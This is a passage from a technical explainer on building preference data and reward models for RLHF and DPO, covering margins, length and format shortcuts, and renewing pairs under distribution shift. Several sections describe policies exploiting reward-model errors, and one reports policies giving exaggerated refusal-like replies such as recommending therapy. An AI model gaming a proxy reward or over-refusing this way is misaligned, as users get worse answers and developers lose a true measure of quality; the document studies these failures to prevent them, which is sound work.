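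The summarisation team also trained and screened its labellers, whereas new annotators often disagreed with the labels in Bai and colleagues' data. Bai and colleagues' data therefore probably had more wrong labels for a filter to remove. Keeping the upper half of the pairs still leaves a mixture of moderate and wide gaps. Cutting further made the results worse for two of the three models trained with PPO, and Lin and colleagues attribute this to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

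In all this work, close pairs alone make poor training data. When Lin and colleagues kept only the pairs with the narrowest score differences, accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. This is likely because the first reward model had already trained on these pairs. It would score two responses similarly when their label contradicted the pattern in the rest of the data, so such labels are over-represented among the closest pairs.

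The same mechanism could affect the recommended filter. If the first model gives higher scores to long responses, it will show wide score differences for pairs whose responses differ greatly in length. The filter will keep those pairs and may discard others that could have corrected the bias. A developer who wants to filter should compare the result with a random subset of the same size, as Lin and colleagues did, and have people judge the final policies.

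Where several people have labelled a pair, the developer can also keep it and train on the votes directly. If a share q of labellers chose response A,

loss = −q log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

For an even split, this loss is lowest when both responses have the same score. Training on the pair then teaches the reward model that the differences between the responses cancel out, instead of pushing their scores apart in a random direction.

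### Adding a margin to the loss

Graded labels allow the training procedure to treat close and clear pairs differently without discarding any. The margin loss in *Llama 2* is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where m depends on the labeller's rating. Meta tried two scales. The small margins were 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the model already scores a "significantly better" response 1 higher than the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. It is 0.69 with the small margin and 2.13 with the large one, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

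The appendix compares three helpfulness models that differ only in the margin:

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better, or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margin raised overall accuracy by about half a point, and by up to 1.6 points on the clearest pairs. The large margin did slightly worse than the small one on the closest pairs. The overall gain is roughly what the summarisation team got from increasing its data by a third, so a margin is worth trying where the grades already exist, but it is a weak reason to start collecting them.

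Margins also stretch the reward scale. If 90% of labellers choose response A and every label carries the top grade, the ordinary loss settles, with enough data, on a score difference of 2.2, the true value under the Bradley–Terry model. The small margin raises it to 3.1 and the large one to 5.1. In practice, Meta's developers saw the scores move towards two extreme groups, more so with the large margin. They warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes and suggested further work on calibration. A developer who adds a margin should therefore adjust the KL penalty to the new scale.

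### Shortcuts through source, length and format

A reward model can reach high accuracy without learning what labellers care about if it relies on shortcuts, which are features that predict the labels in the training pairs but aren't the reason for them. When two models write the responses and one usually wins, any feature that distinguishes that model's responses can become a shortcut, including their typical length, bullet points or a stock opening phrase.

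Overall accuracy can hide whether a reward model has learned to judge quality or only to recognise which model wrote each response. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 test pairs come from two different models and 400 from one model, and that the better model wins 76% of the mixed pairs. A reward model that always prefers the better model's response is right on 76% of the mixed pairs and 50% of the others, or about 66% overall. A reward model that judges quality correctly on 68% of both kinds scores only slightly higher overall, but on the pairs from one model it scores 68% against 50%.

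The shortcut of scoring a response by which model wrote it becomes harmful in policy training. All the responses then come from one policy, so authorship no longer separates good responses from bad ones. The reward model may instead give higher scores when the policy imitates the habits of the model whose responses labellers usually preferred. If that model used headings, the policy will add them whether or not they help the reader.

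The DeltaQwen pairs described earlier come close to a direct test. The larger model's response always won, and the resulting reward model was poor. However, a rule rather than a person labelled those pairs, and it chose the larger model's response even when the smaller model's was better. Human labellers would correct some of those cases, so the shortcut would probably be less severe.

Artificial errors create a similar problem. When a developer makes the rejected response by inserting a mistake into a good one, the reward model tends to learn to tell edited text from original text, and often generalises poorly to natural mistakes. For example, the altered sentence may fit its surroundings badly, which is easier to detect than the factual error. This weakens Gooding and Mansoor's suggestion to generate and label the easy, high-agreement pairs automatically so that people can concentrate on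 difficult ones. For questions with a known answer, a safer way to automate this is to sample several responses from the same model and rank the correct ones above the incorrect ones, because the mistakes are then ones the model really makes.

Length is the shortcut with the most evidence from human labels. Stiennon and colleagues had their reward models judge the same pairs of original and improved summaries as their labellers:

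| Effect of the edit | Labellers prefer the edit | Small reward model prefers it | Large reward model prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer summary | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Shorter summary | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |

The reward models nearly matched people when an improvement added words, but were 10 to 13 points below them when it removed words. Random disagreement among labellers cannot explain this gap. A reward model always scores the same response the same way, so if it had learned the labellers' standards, it should rank the improved version higher more consistently than individual people do.

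Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward models on summaries altered in ways that should make them worse. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the large model scored the original higher 97.4% of the time, so it was not relying on surface features alone. But it scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the small model.

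The clearest failure involved posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of the human-written summaries. The small model preferred the correct original only 34.3% of the time, and the large model 74.5%. In many other Reddit posts, people do ask for advice, and a good summary includes the request. The small model had probably learned to favour summaries containing the question, whether or not the poster had asked it.

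### How to test for shortcuts

A developer can first find out how much the labels depend on information that has nothing to do with content. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of this form to their comparisons:

log odds of preferring A = s(source of A) − s(source of B) + λ log(length of A / length of B)

In the regression, s measures how often each source wins after accounting for length, and λ measures the effect of length. With λ = 0.7, a response twice as long as an otherwise equal one would win 62% of the time. The researchers used the regression to compare policies at equal length, and found that length explained about a third of their large feedback-trained model's advantage over the supervised one. The regression can also serve as a baseline for a reward model. If source and length alone predict 64% of held-out labels, a reward model with 66% accuracy may have learned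 little else. Adding counts of headings, bullet points and bold text extends the baseline to cover format.

The next step is to train a classifier to predict from the text which model wrote each response, and to test it on unseen prompts. If two models each wrote half the responses, accuracy near 50% means the texts carry few usable traces of their origin. High accuracy shows that the shortcut is available, but not that the reward model uses it. The best model's responses may be recognisable because they are better organised, which may also be why labellers like them.

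Accuracy on same-policy pairs gives more direct evidence. Stiennon and colleagues measured it on pairs sampled from one model at one temperature, so that differences between policies could not affect the result. The table shows how often an individual labeller agreed with another labeller, with each reward model and with a rule that always picks the longer summary. Margins are one standard error.

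| Model that wrote both summaries | Another labeller | Large reward model | Small reward model | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervised | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 65.8% ± 2.0 | 54.4% ± 1.3 |
| Large supervised | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 56.9% ± 0.6 |
| Large, trained on human feedback | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 | 55.8% ± 2.2 |

Both reward models scored well above 50% on the supervised models' summaries, so they had learned more than how to identify each summary's source. On summaries from the feedback-trained model, however, the small reward model was hardly better than always picking the longer one. Part of this drop in accuracy comes from harder pairs, since the labellers also agreed less often, and part may come from the change of policy.

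On the same pairs, the small reward model chose the longer summary 62.0% of the time, compared with 55.8% for individual labellers. This difference does not prove a length bias, because a perfect reward model would predict the majority preference and leave out the random variation. If 56% of labellers preferred the longer summary in every pair, such a model would choose it every time. It is fairer to compare the reward model with the majority vote of several labellers. The editing test avoids this problem because a person tried to make one version better.

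Developers can run a similar test on their own pairs. They change one feature in each of a few hundred responses while keeping the content the same, for example by turning bullet points into sentences or rewriting a response in the other model's style. The average change in the reward model's score measures the feature's effect. A change of 0.5 is equivalent to a 50–50 split among labellers becoming 62–38. People should then compare a sample of the original and altered versions, because readers may find bullet points easier to follow.

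These tests are practical to run. About 200 same-policy pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing. Distinguishing 65% accuracy on same-policy pairs from 70% on mixed pairs takes about 1,400 pairs of each kind. If the reward model relies on which model wrote a response, the developer can add same-policy pairs, or match the two models' responses on length and format before labelling.

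### What pairs from one prompt cannot teach

Even a reward model that uses no shortcuts learns only relative quality from the pairs, because each label compares two responses to the same prompt. Suppose it gives scores of 4 and 3 to two helpful answers about cooking, and −3 and −4 to two dangerous answers about medicine. If labellers preferred the higher-scoring response in each pair, the loss on each pair is 0.31. Giving the medical answers 4 and 3 and the cooking answers −3 and −4 would leave the loss unchanged. The training data therefore contain no direct evidence that the cooking answers are acceptable and the medical ones are not.

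For its safety data, Meta also asked annotators whether each response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs and unsafe in 35%. The remaining 18% compared a safe response with an unsafe one. A preference label alone would not distinguish these three groups, and it would mark an unsafe response as "chosen" whenever both were unsafe.

An experiment in the appendix of *Llama 2* measures the effect of the extra labels. Meta trained one safety model on preferences alone and another with an additional loss term for distinguishing safe from unsafe responses. The last column of the results table gives the share of unsafe responses that score below a fixed threshold.

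| Training | Accuracy, all safety pairs | Accuracy, safe response preferred to unsafe | Unsafe responses detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 63.7% | 93.0% | 73.0% |
| With the safety term | 64.5% | 94.3% | 90.4% |

The model trained on preferences alone almost always ranked the safe response in a pair above the unsafe one, but it missed 27% of unsafe responses when it scored them individually. The additional term reduced the misses to about 10% and changed accuracy on pairs by only about one percentage point. Lowering all the scores would also reduce the misses, and the comparison does not rule this out because it does not count the safe responses that the model wrongly rejected.

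During PPO, Meta used the safety model's score for prompts tagged as risky and for any response whose safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. At this threshold, 89% of the responses that the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. Tagging risky prompts in advance covered some of the unsafe responses that the model missed.

Comparisons across prompts are equally uncertain. PPO can work without them, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the best policy. Comparable scores are necessary for other common uses, such as keeping the best 10,000 responses in a whole dataset or finding the prompts on which the policy does worst. Meta took falling scores over successive batches as a sign that its annotators' prompts had become harder. The prompts may well have become harder, since Meta had asked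 for that, but the scores of a reward model trained only on pairs could also drift as the prompts' subjects change.

Meta offers some evidence that its reward scores are comparable across prompts. Three people rated each of a set of responses from 1 to 7, and the average reward rose with the rating. The developers concluded that they could use the reward to judge single responses, even though the model had trained only on comparisons. Because one network scores the responses to every prompt, it may well apply a similar standard to all of them. But the average reward can rise with the rating even if the scores for individual prompts are far too high or too low. A better test would measure how widely scores vary among responses that received the same human rating on different prompts.

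A developer who needs absolute judgements has to collect information that pairs leave out. The easiest addition is to ask the labeller, after the comparison, whether each response is acceptable, since the labeller has already read both. Another option is to compare responses to different prompts, although the encouraging results for this came from comparisons made by a reward model instead of people. A third is to score a reference answer to every prompt and subtract its score from those of the other responses. The unknown constant then cancels, and the result measures how much better a response is than the reference. This measure is only as useful as the reference, and human-written references can be poor.

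## Renewing the pairs as the model changes

All these tests evaluate a reward model on responses that resemble its training pairs. Policy training then changes what the policy writes, until many of its responses are unlike any the labellers have compared, a change called distribution shift. The old labels remain correct for the old responses, but they become a poorer guide to the responses the reward model now has to score.

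### How old labels mislead a new policy

Suppose labellers like answers that contain examples, up to a point. An answer with n examples has a true reward of n − n²/10, which is highest at five examples. The supervised model's answers contain one to three examples, so the labelled pairs only cover that range. A reward model that adds a fixed amount per example learns to add about 0.6, and it predicts how labellers split on these pairs to within three percentage points.

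| Examples in the answer | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |

Policy training makes answers with more examples more probable because the reward model scores them higher. This helps at first, since five examples are better than three. Beyond five, the true reward falls while the score keeps rising. The reward model predicts that 86% of labellers would prefer eight examples to five, but only 29% would. Held-out pairs from the old batch cannot reveal this error because none of their answers has more than three examples. A hundred new labels comparing answers with five and eight examples would reveal it.

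This can happen even if the reward model has no systematic fault. Suppose its errors on unfamiliar responses are random and vary as much as the true rewards do. A response can then score high because it is good or because the error is in its favour. If rewards and errors both follow bell curves, a response that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average, and the other 1.5 points are error. Policy training favours high-scoring responses, so it also favours responses whose errors raise their scores. The KL penalty slows the policy's movement but does not correct the scores.

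Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran into distribution shift in their safety training. They had asked labellers to provoke harmful replies and choose the more harmful of each pair, so the conversations grew steadily more harmful and the data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores moved to the upper end of the range found in the labelled data. Earlier in the project, many policies had given the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers attribute this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

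### Anthropic's weekly updates

For helpfulness, the team collected labels on progressively better responses. The base set contains labels on replies from a 52-billion-parameter model trained to behave as if a prompt full of helpful, honest and harmless conversations came before every exchange. The team then trained a reward model on the base set, used it to pick the best of several samples (usually 16) from the same starting model, and collected labels on those picks. In the last stage, which it called "online" collection, the team collected labels on policies trained with reinforcement learning, which it replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

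| Set | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | 22,000 | 67% |

In each online round, the researchers trained the best policy they could, had labellers compare its replies, added the new labels to all the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies more alike, they showed labellers replies from several snapshots at once, taken from different points in a training run and from different rounds. This also let them compare the snapshots while they collected training data.

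The final reward model scored the best-of-N set higher than the base set, and the online set higher still. The two later sets also contained many more of the very high-scoring responses that had been scarce in the base set. Because the reward model was trained on these labels, its scores are not independent evidence of improvement, but labellers also clearly preferred the online policies to earlier ones.

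The final reward model was trained on all three sets but was least accurate on the newest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a perfect reward model would reach 74% accuracy if every pair had a quality gap of 1.05, and 67% if every gap were 0.71. Narrower gaps could therefore explain the whole decline, although the reward model may also have been worse at ranking the newer responses.

Accuracy fell similarly as Bai and colleagues raised the score that both responses in a pair had to exceed to be kept. They give three reasons: good responses differ more subtly, they are rarer in the training data, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. New labels help most with the shortage of data, but they cannot make two equally good responses easier to tell apart.

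The first comparison between online and older policies was unfair, because the online policy had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for this, the researchers trained one reward model on the base set, which had about 44,000 comparisons, and another on a mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each set. They trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Labellers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture, so the benefit did not come from having more labels.

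This is the best human evidence for renewing pairs, but a third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weekly policies contributed. It also didn't include a run on online data alone. The labels in the mixture were newer on average, and the researchers believe their labellers probably improved during the project, so better labelling may explain part of the result. To rule that out, a team would need to have the same people label old-policy and new-policy pairs in the same weeks.

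Even with online data, the reward model overestimated how much labellers would prefer later snapshots of the policy. Much of the error arose because the policy wrote only the final reply to conversations produced by other models during training, whereas the snapshots wrote every reply in the human tests. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the labellers' conversations, its predictions matched people's choices much more closely. For multi-turn chat, a new batch should therefore contain new conversations, because new replies to old conversations would miss changes in the model's earlier turns.

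### Meta's fourteen batches

Meta collected its own preference labels in 14 weekly batches. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is not trained on the kind of responses the updated chat model produces, so Meta gathered new pairs with the latest chat model before each new round of tuning. The paper gives no figure for how far or how quickly accuracy fell without new pairs.

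Meta's batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more annotators joined and became faster. As a result, the last four batches supplied 55% of the labels and the first seven only 20%. Meta kept its old labels, but this growth still gave recent policies most of the weight. If all 14 batches had been the same size, the last four would have supplied only 29% of the labels.

The responses also grew longer, from an average of 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. A reward model trained only on the early batches would have had to score responses much longer than most of those in its training data.

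For the next batch, Meta also sampled responses from both the new model and the previous one. Labellers' choices then showed whether the new model was better on new prompts, without any extra labelling. Using two models also made the responses somewhat more varied.

### How much old data to keep

Old pairs remain useful because policy training usually starts over each round. Bai and colleagues trained a new policy from their starting model in each round, and Meta began each new RLHF version from its base model. The new policy first writes the same kinds of response as the old one did, and the reward model has to score those correctly before it can guide the policy further.

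Suppose a developer in the worked case discards the old pairs and trains only on answers with five to eight examples. In that range, each additional example lowers true reward by 0.3 on average. The simple reward model learns this rate and gives its highest score to an answer with no examples, whose true reward is zero. Keeping both sets of pairs solves the problem only if the reward model is flexible enough to learn that examples help up to five and hurt afterwards. A model that assigns a single fixed amount per example would learn a value between +0.6 and −0.3.

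Meta saw no harm from keeping public comparisons of other models' responses, but it did adjust the proportions of the training mixture. It trained the safety reward model on a mixture with 10% helpfulness data, which especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. The preference in those pairs depends more on helpfulness than on safety, so the relevant labels came from outside the safety project.

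In *Llama 2*, Meta fine-tuned each chat model up to the third RLHF version only on the best responses sampled from the version before. The third version became worse at writing rhyming lines in poems because its training examples no longer included enough good rhymes. Meta then added top-scoring responses from all earlier versions to the fine-tuning data and reports a considerable improvement, without figures. Meta had not removed any preference labels, so the episode doesn't show what happens to a reward model if it trains only on recent pairs, without the old labels.

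Neither project varied the share of old labels while holding everything else fixed. A developer can run that test without buying more labels by training one reward model on all the batches and another without the oldest ones, then comparing their accuracy on pairs from the newest policy and on pairs from the supervised model. If the oldest batches don't affect accuracy on either set of pairs, dropping them saves some computing time. If they improve accuracy on the supervised model's pairs, the reward model will need them to score responses at the start of the next policy's training.

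### Updating a reward model without new labels

Labelling takes weeks, so some researchers have tried to adapt reward models using only the labels they already have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows mathematically that a reward model fitted to the supervised model's responses gives inconsistent estimates for a later policy, meaning that even unlimited labels of the old kind would not lead to the right parameters. In the worked case, more labels on answers with one to three examples would only confirm the figure of 0.6.

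The proposed remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to labelled responses that the current policy is more likely to generate than the supervised model was, and less weight to those it is less likely to generate. The paper reports that retraining the reward model this way after every few policy updates significantly improved results on summarisation and chat. The method requires the probability that the original model gave to each labelled response, which a developer can easily record but will not have for most public datasets.

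Weighting can only emphasise responses that already have labels. If the policy now writes five examples per answer, the procedure gives most weight to old pairs with two and three examples. The estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.5 per example, which is closer to the truth but still pushes the policy to write more than five.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also uses unlabelled responses from the newest policy. During PPO, the researchers repeatedly sampled from the updated policy and adapted the reward model to those samples. They could measure true reward directly by checking whether the policy complied with requests it should answer and refused those it shouldn't. Training went faster than with a fixed reward model, and the final policy did better on a separate test. But unlabelled responses don't show what people think of them, so the method relies on the old standard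 still applying. That assumption is plausible for refusals but fails in the worked case.

Reward models can also remain useful when responses differ a fair amount from those they were trained on. Bai and colleagues gathered almost all their labels on responses from models with 52 billion parameters, yet policies less than a fiftieth that size improved when trained against reward models built from those labels. Training was less stable for the small policies, which the team thinks was likely because their responses differed from the reward model's training data.

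None of these results comes from comparing a reward model trained on on-policy pairs with one trained on an equal number of off-policy pairs, all labelled at the same time by the same people.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs for DPO

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs written by the policy in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Off-policy pairs come from older or other models. The distinction should matter more for DPO than for a reward model, which can apply what it learned from other models' responses to whatever the policy writes next. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the labelled responses, so if the policy would almost never write the rejected response, making it rarer has little direct effect. The advantage of off-policy pairs is that they can contain a better answer than any the policy would produce.

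*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested off-policy and on-policy pairs on five models. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many models, and each model wrote its own on-policy responses to the same prompts. The preference model PairRM labelled all the pairs in place of people. The researchers trained each model for two rounds, using every combination of the two pair types, and an AI judge compared the trained models' responses with reference answers. The table gives length-adjusted win rates in per cent.

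| Pairs used | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
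| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama 3, which had already been through instruction training, did better with its own responses every time. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from other models' responses as from its own in the first round. After that round, it did better with its own. Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia did better with off-policy pairs in all nine comparisons. Most of those differences are no larger than the sampling error of a test with 805 questions, but they are all in the same direction.

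Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so it first needs varied responses from elsewhere to learn what people want. Once it writes good responses fairly often, it gains more from high-quality pairs. They tested the idea by training Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. When training started from the supervised model, Zephyr's win rate rose by 5.4 points with Llama 3's responses, 5.6 with its own and 12.7 with UltraFeedback's. When it started after a round on UltraFeedback, the gains were 8.6, 12.5 and 3.0 points, in the same order.

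The comparison supports the claim about variety in the first round, where Zephyr's own responses and Llama's were about equally unhelpful. In the second round, Zephyr's responses gave the larger gain, so if they were weaker than Llama's, quality can't be the whole explanation. Zephyr seems to have gained about four points from writing the responses itself, but this advantage is uncertain because it disappears in the win rates without the length adjustment (36.9% and 37.0%).

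The paper also proposes a way to choose between the two kinds of data. For each prompt, it takes two responses from the current policy and two from the older dataset, compares each policy response with each dataset response, and counts how often the policy's response wins. If the policy wins more than 50% of the comparisons, the rule selects on-policy pairs. This rule picked the better data in 14 of the 15 cases in the table, although several cases involve the same model. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, where the policy's responses won 58% of the comparisons but off-policy pairs gave the better result. The paper's written formula gives the share won by the older dataset, but its scores fit the results only if they are the policy's share.

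Training on off-policy pairs and then on-policy ones may work with one training method but not another. With SLiC-HF, an alternative to DPO, Llama 3's score rose to 28.9% after off-policy pairs, then fell to 12.7% after a round of on-policy pairs. DPO showed no such drop on the same sequence.

Other experiments disagree about where on-policy pairs help. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), which varied only the data used for DPO, reports that on-policy pairs mostly help on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It recommends mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) tested DPO and several variants, and all of them did better with on-policy pairs. However, the reward model that selected those pairs favoured long responses, and the trained models became wordier. Llama 3's large gains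 in the table came from general questions, which doesn't fit the pattern in *SIMPLEMIX*. These papers use different models and labelling rules, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

A developer can also reduce the mismatch by moving the policy towards the data, for example by fine-tuning it on the chosen responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats distribution shift as a setting to tune. It tests each method with and without this fine-tuning, and with three kinds of pairs. These are the dataset's own pairs, the best and worst of six samples from the model, and two random samples from the model. In several cases, DPO did better with the random pairs than with the best-and-worst pairs. The paper calls the model's own samples "off-policy" because the model generated them before training began, but most other papers would call them on-policy.

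People cannot label a pair after every training step, so the version that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes is the practical one for human labelling. The developer samples a batch of pairs from the latest checkpoint before training starts or resumes, has people label it, and mixes it with older pairs.

### When the policy's own responses become equally good

As a model improves, the quality gaps within same-policy pairs may shrink for two reasons. The responses may become more alike, as described in the section on temperature, or they may stay just as varied but differ less in reward because the policy is near the optimum. In the worked case, answers with one and three examples differ by 1.2 in true reward. Once the policy gives four to six examples, the number of examples varies just as much, but the true rewards differ by at most 0.1.

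Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs that Meta's annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. *Llama 2* attributes the trend to better chat models, which left annotators choosing between two good responses. The annotators and prompts also changed over this period, so model quality may not be the only cause.

Discarding near ties also raises the cost of each usable label. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison on which the labeller gave the weakest grade of preference. Under that rule, labellers produce fewer usable labels per hour as the policy's responses converge in quality.

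Paying for more labels on the same pairs is a poor remedy, because near ties take many labels to resolve and resolving them improves the policy very little. Labels are more useful on prompts where the policy still makes mistakes. Meta took a similar approach, asking annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and work up to harder ones that taught the model new skills. Sampling from several snapshots, readjusting the temperature and editing responses can also restore some variety between responses.

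### Signs that a new batch is due

Developers can detect some warning signs without new labels. For example, they can compare the reward model's scores for the policy's current responses with its scores for the labelled ones. If most of the current responses score higher than nearly all the labelled ones, as happened with harmlessness at Anthropic, the reward model is scoring a kind of response that was rare in its training data.

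Another check that needs no extra labels uses two reward models. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. A growing difference shows that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the model it was trained against. Agreement doesn't rule out exploitation, because both models learned from the same kinds of response and can make the same errors. Meta ran a similar check with a reward model trained on varied public data and had seen no divergence when it published, possibly because it kept renewing its own data.

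How far the policy has moved is also worth recording. In Anthropic's runs, the gain in score grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. A developer who renews pairs each time the score rises by a fixed amount will therefore let the policy move further between each batch and the next.

A small sample of new labels gives stronger evidence. If a reward model is 74% accurate on a large set of old pairs, about 320 labels on the current policy's pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%. Accuracy can also fall because the responses in each pair are closer in quality, so two people need to label some of these pairs to measure how often they agree. If accuracy has fallen but agreement has not, the reward model is out of date. If both have fallen, more pairs of the same kind may not help much,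 and the developer should first look for harder prompts or more varied responses.

Comparing the current checkpoint with the last one that labellers saw directly tests whether the reward model's scores still predict labellers' choices. Suppose the reward model scores the new response 1 higher in every pair, which predicts that labellers will choose it 73% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time in 400 comparisons, the gap is well outside the margin of error of about 5 points, and the true advantage is closer to 0.4. If they choose it 50% of the time or less, the latest training has probably brought no improvement that people can see, and the developer should stop optimising against this reward model until new labels arrive.

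Delivery times limit how quickly a developer can act on these signs. With the six-week contracts that Lambert describes, a policy that keeps training while people label its responses will have changed before the labels come back. Pausing policy training after sampling the batch avoids this. A developer who can't pause training can order smaller batches more often, so that each one reaches the reward model while the policy still writes similar responses.
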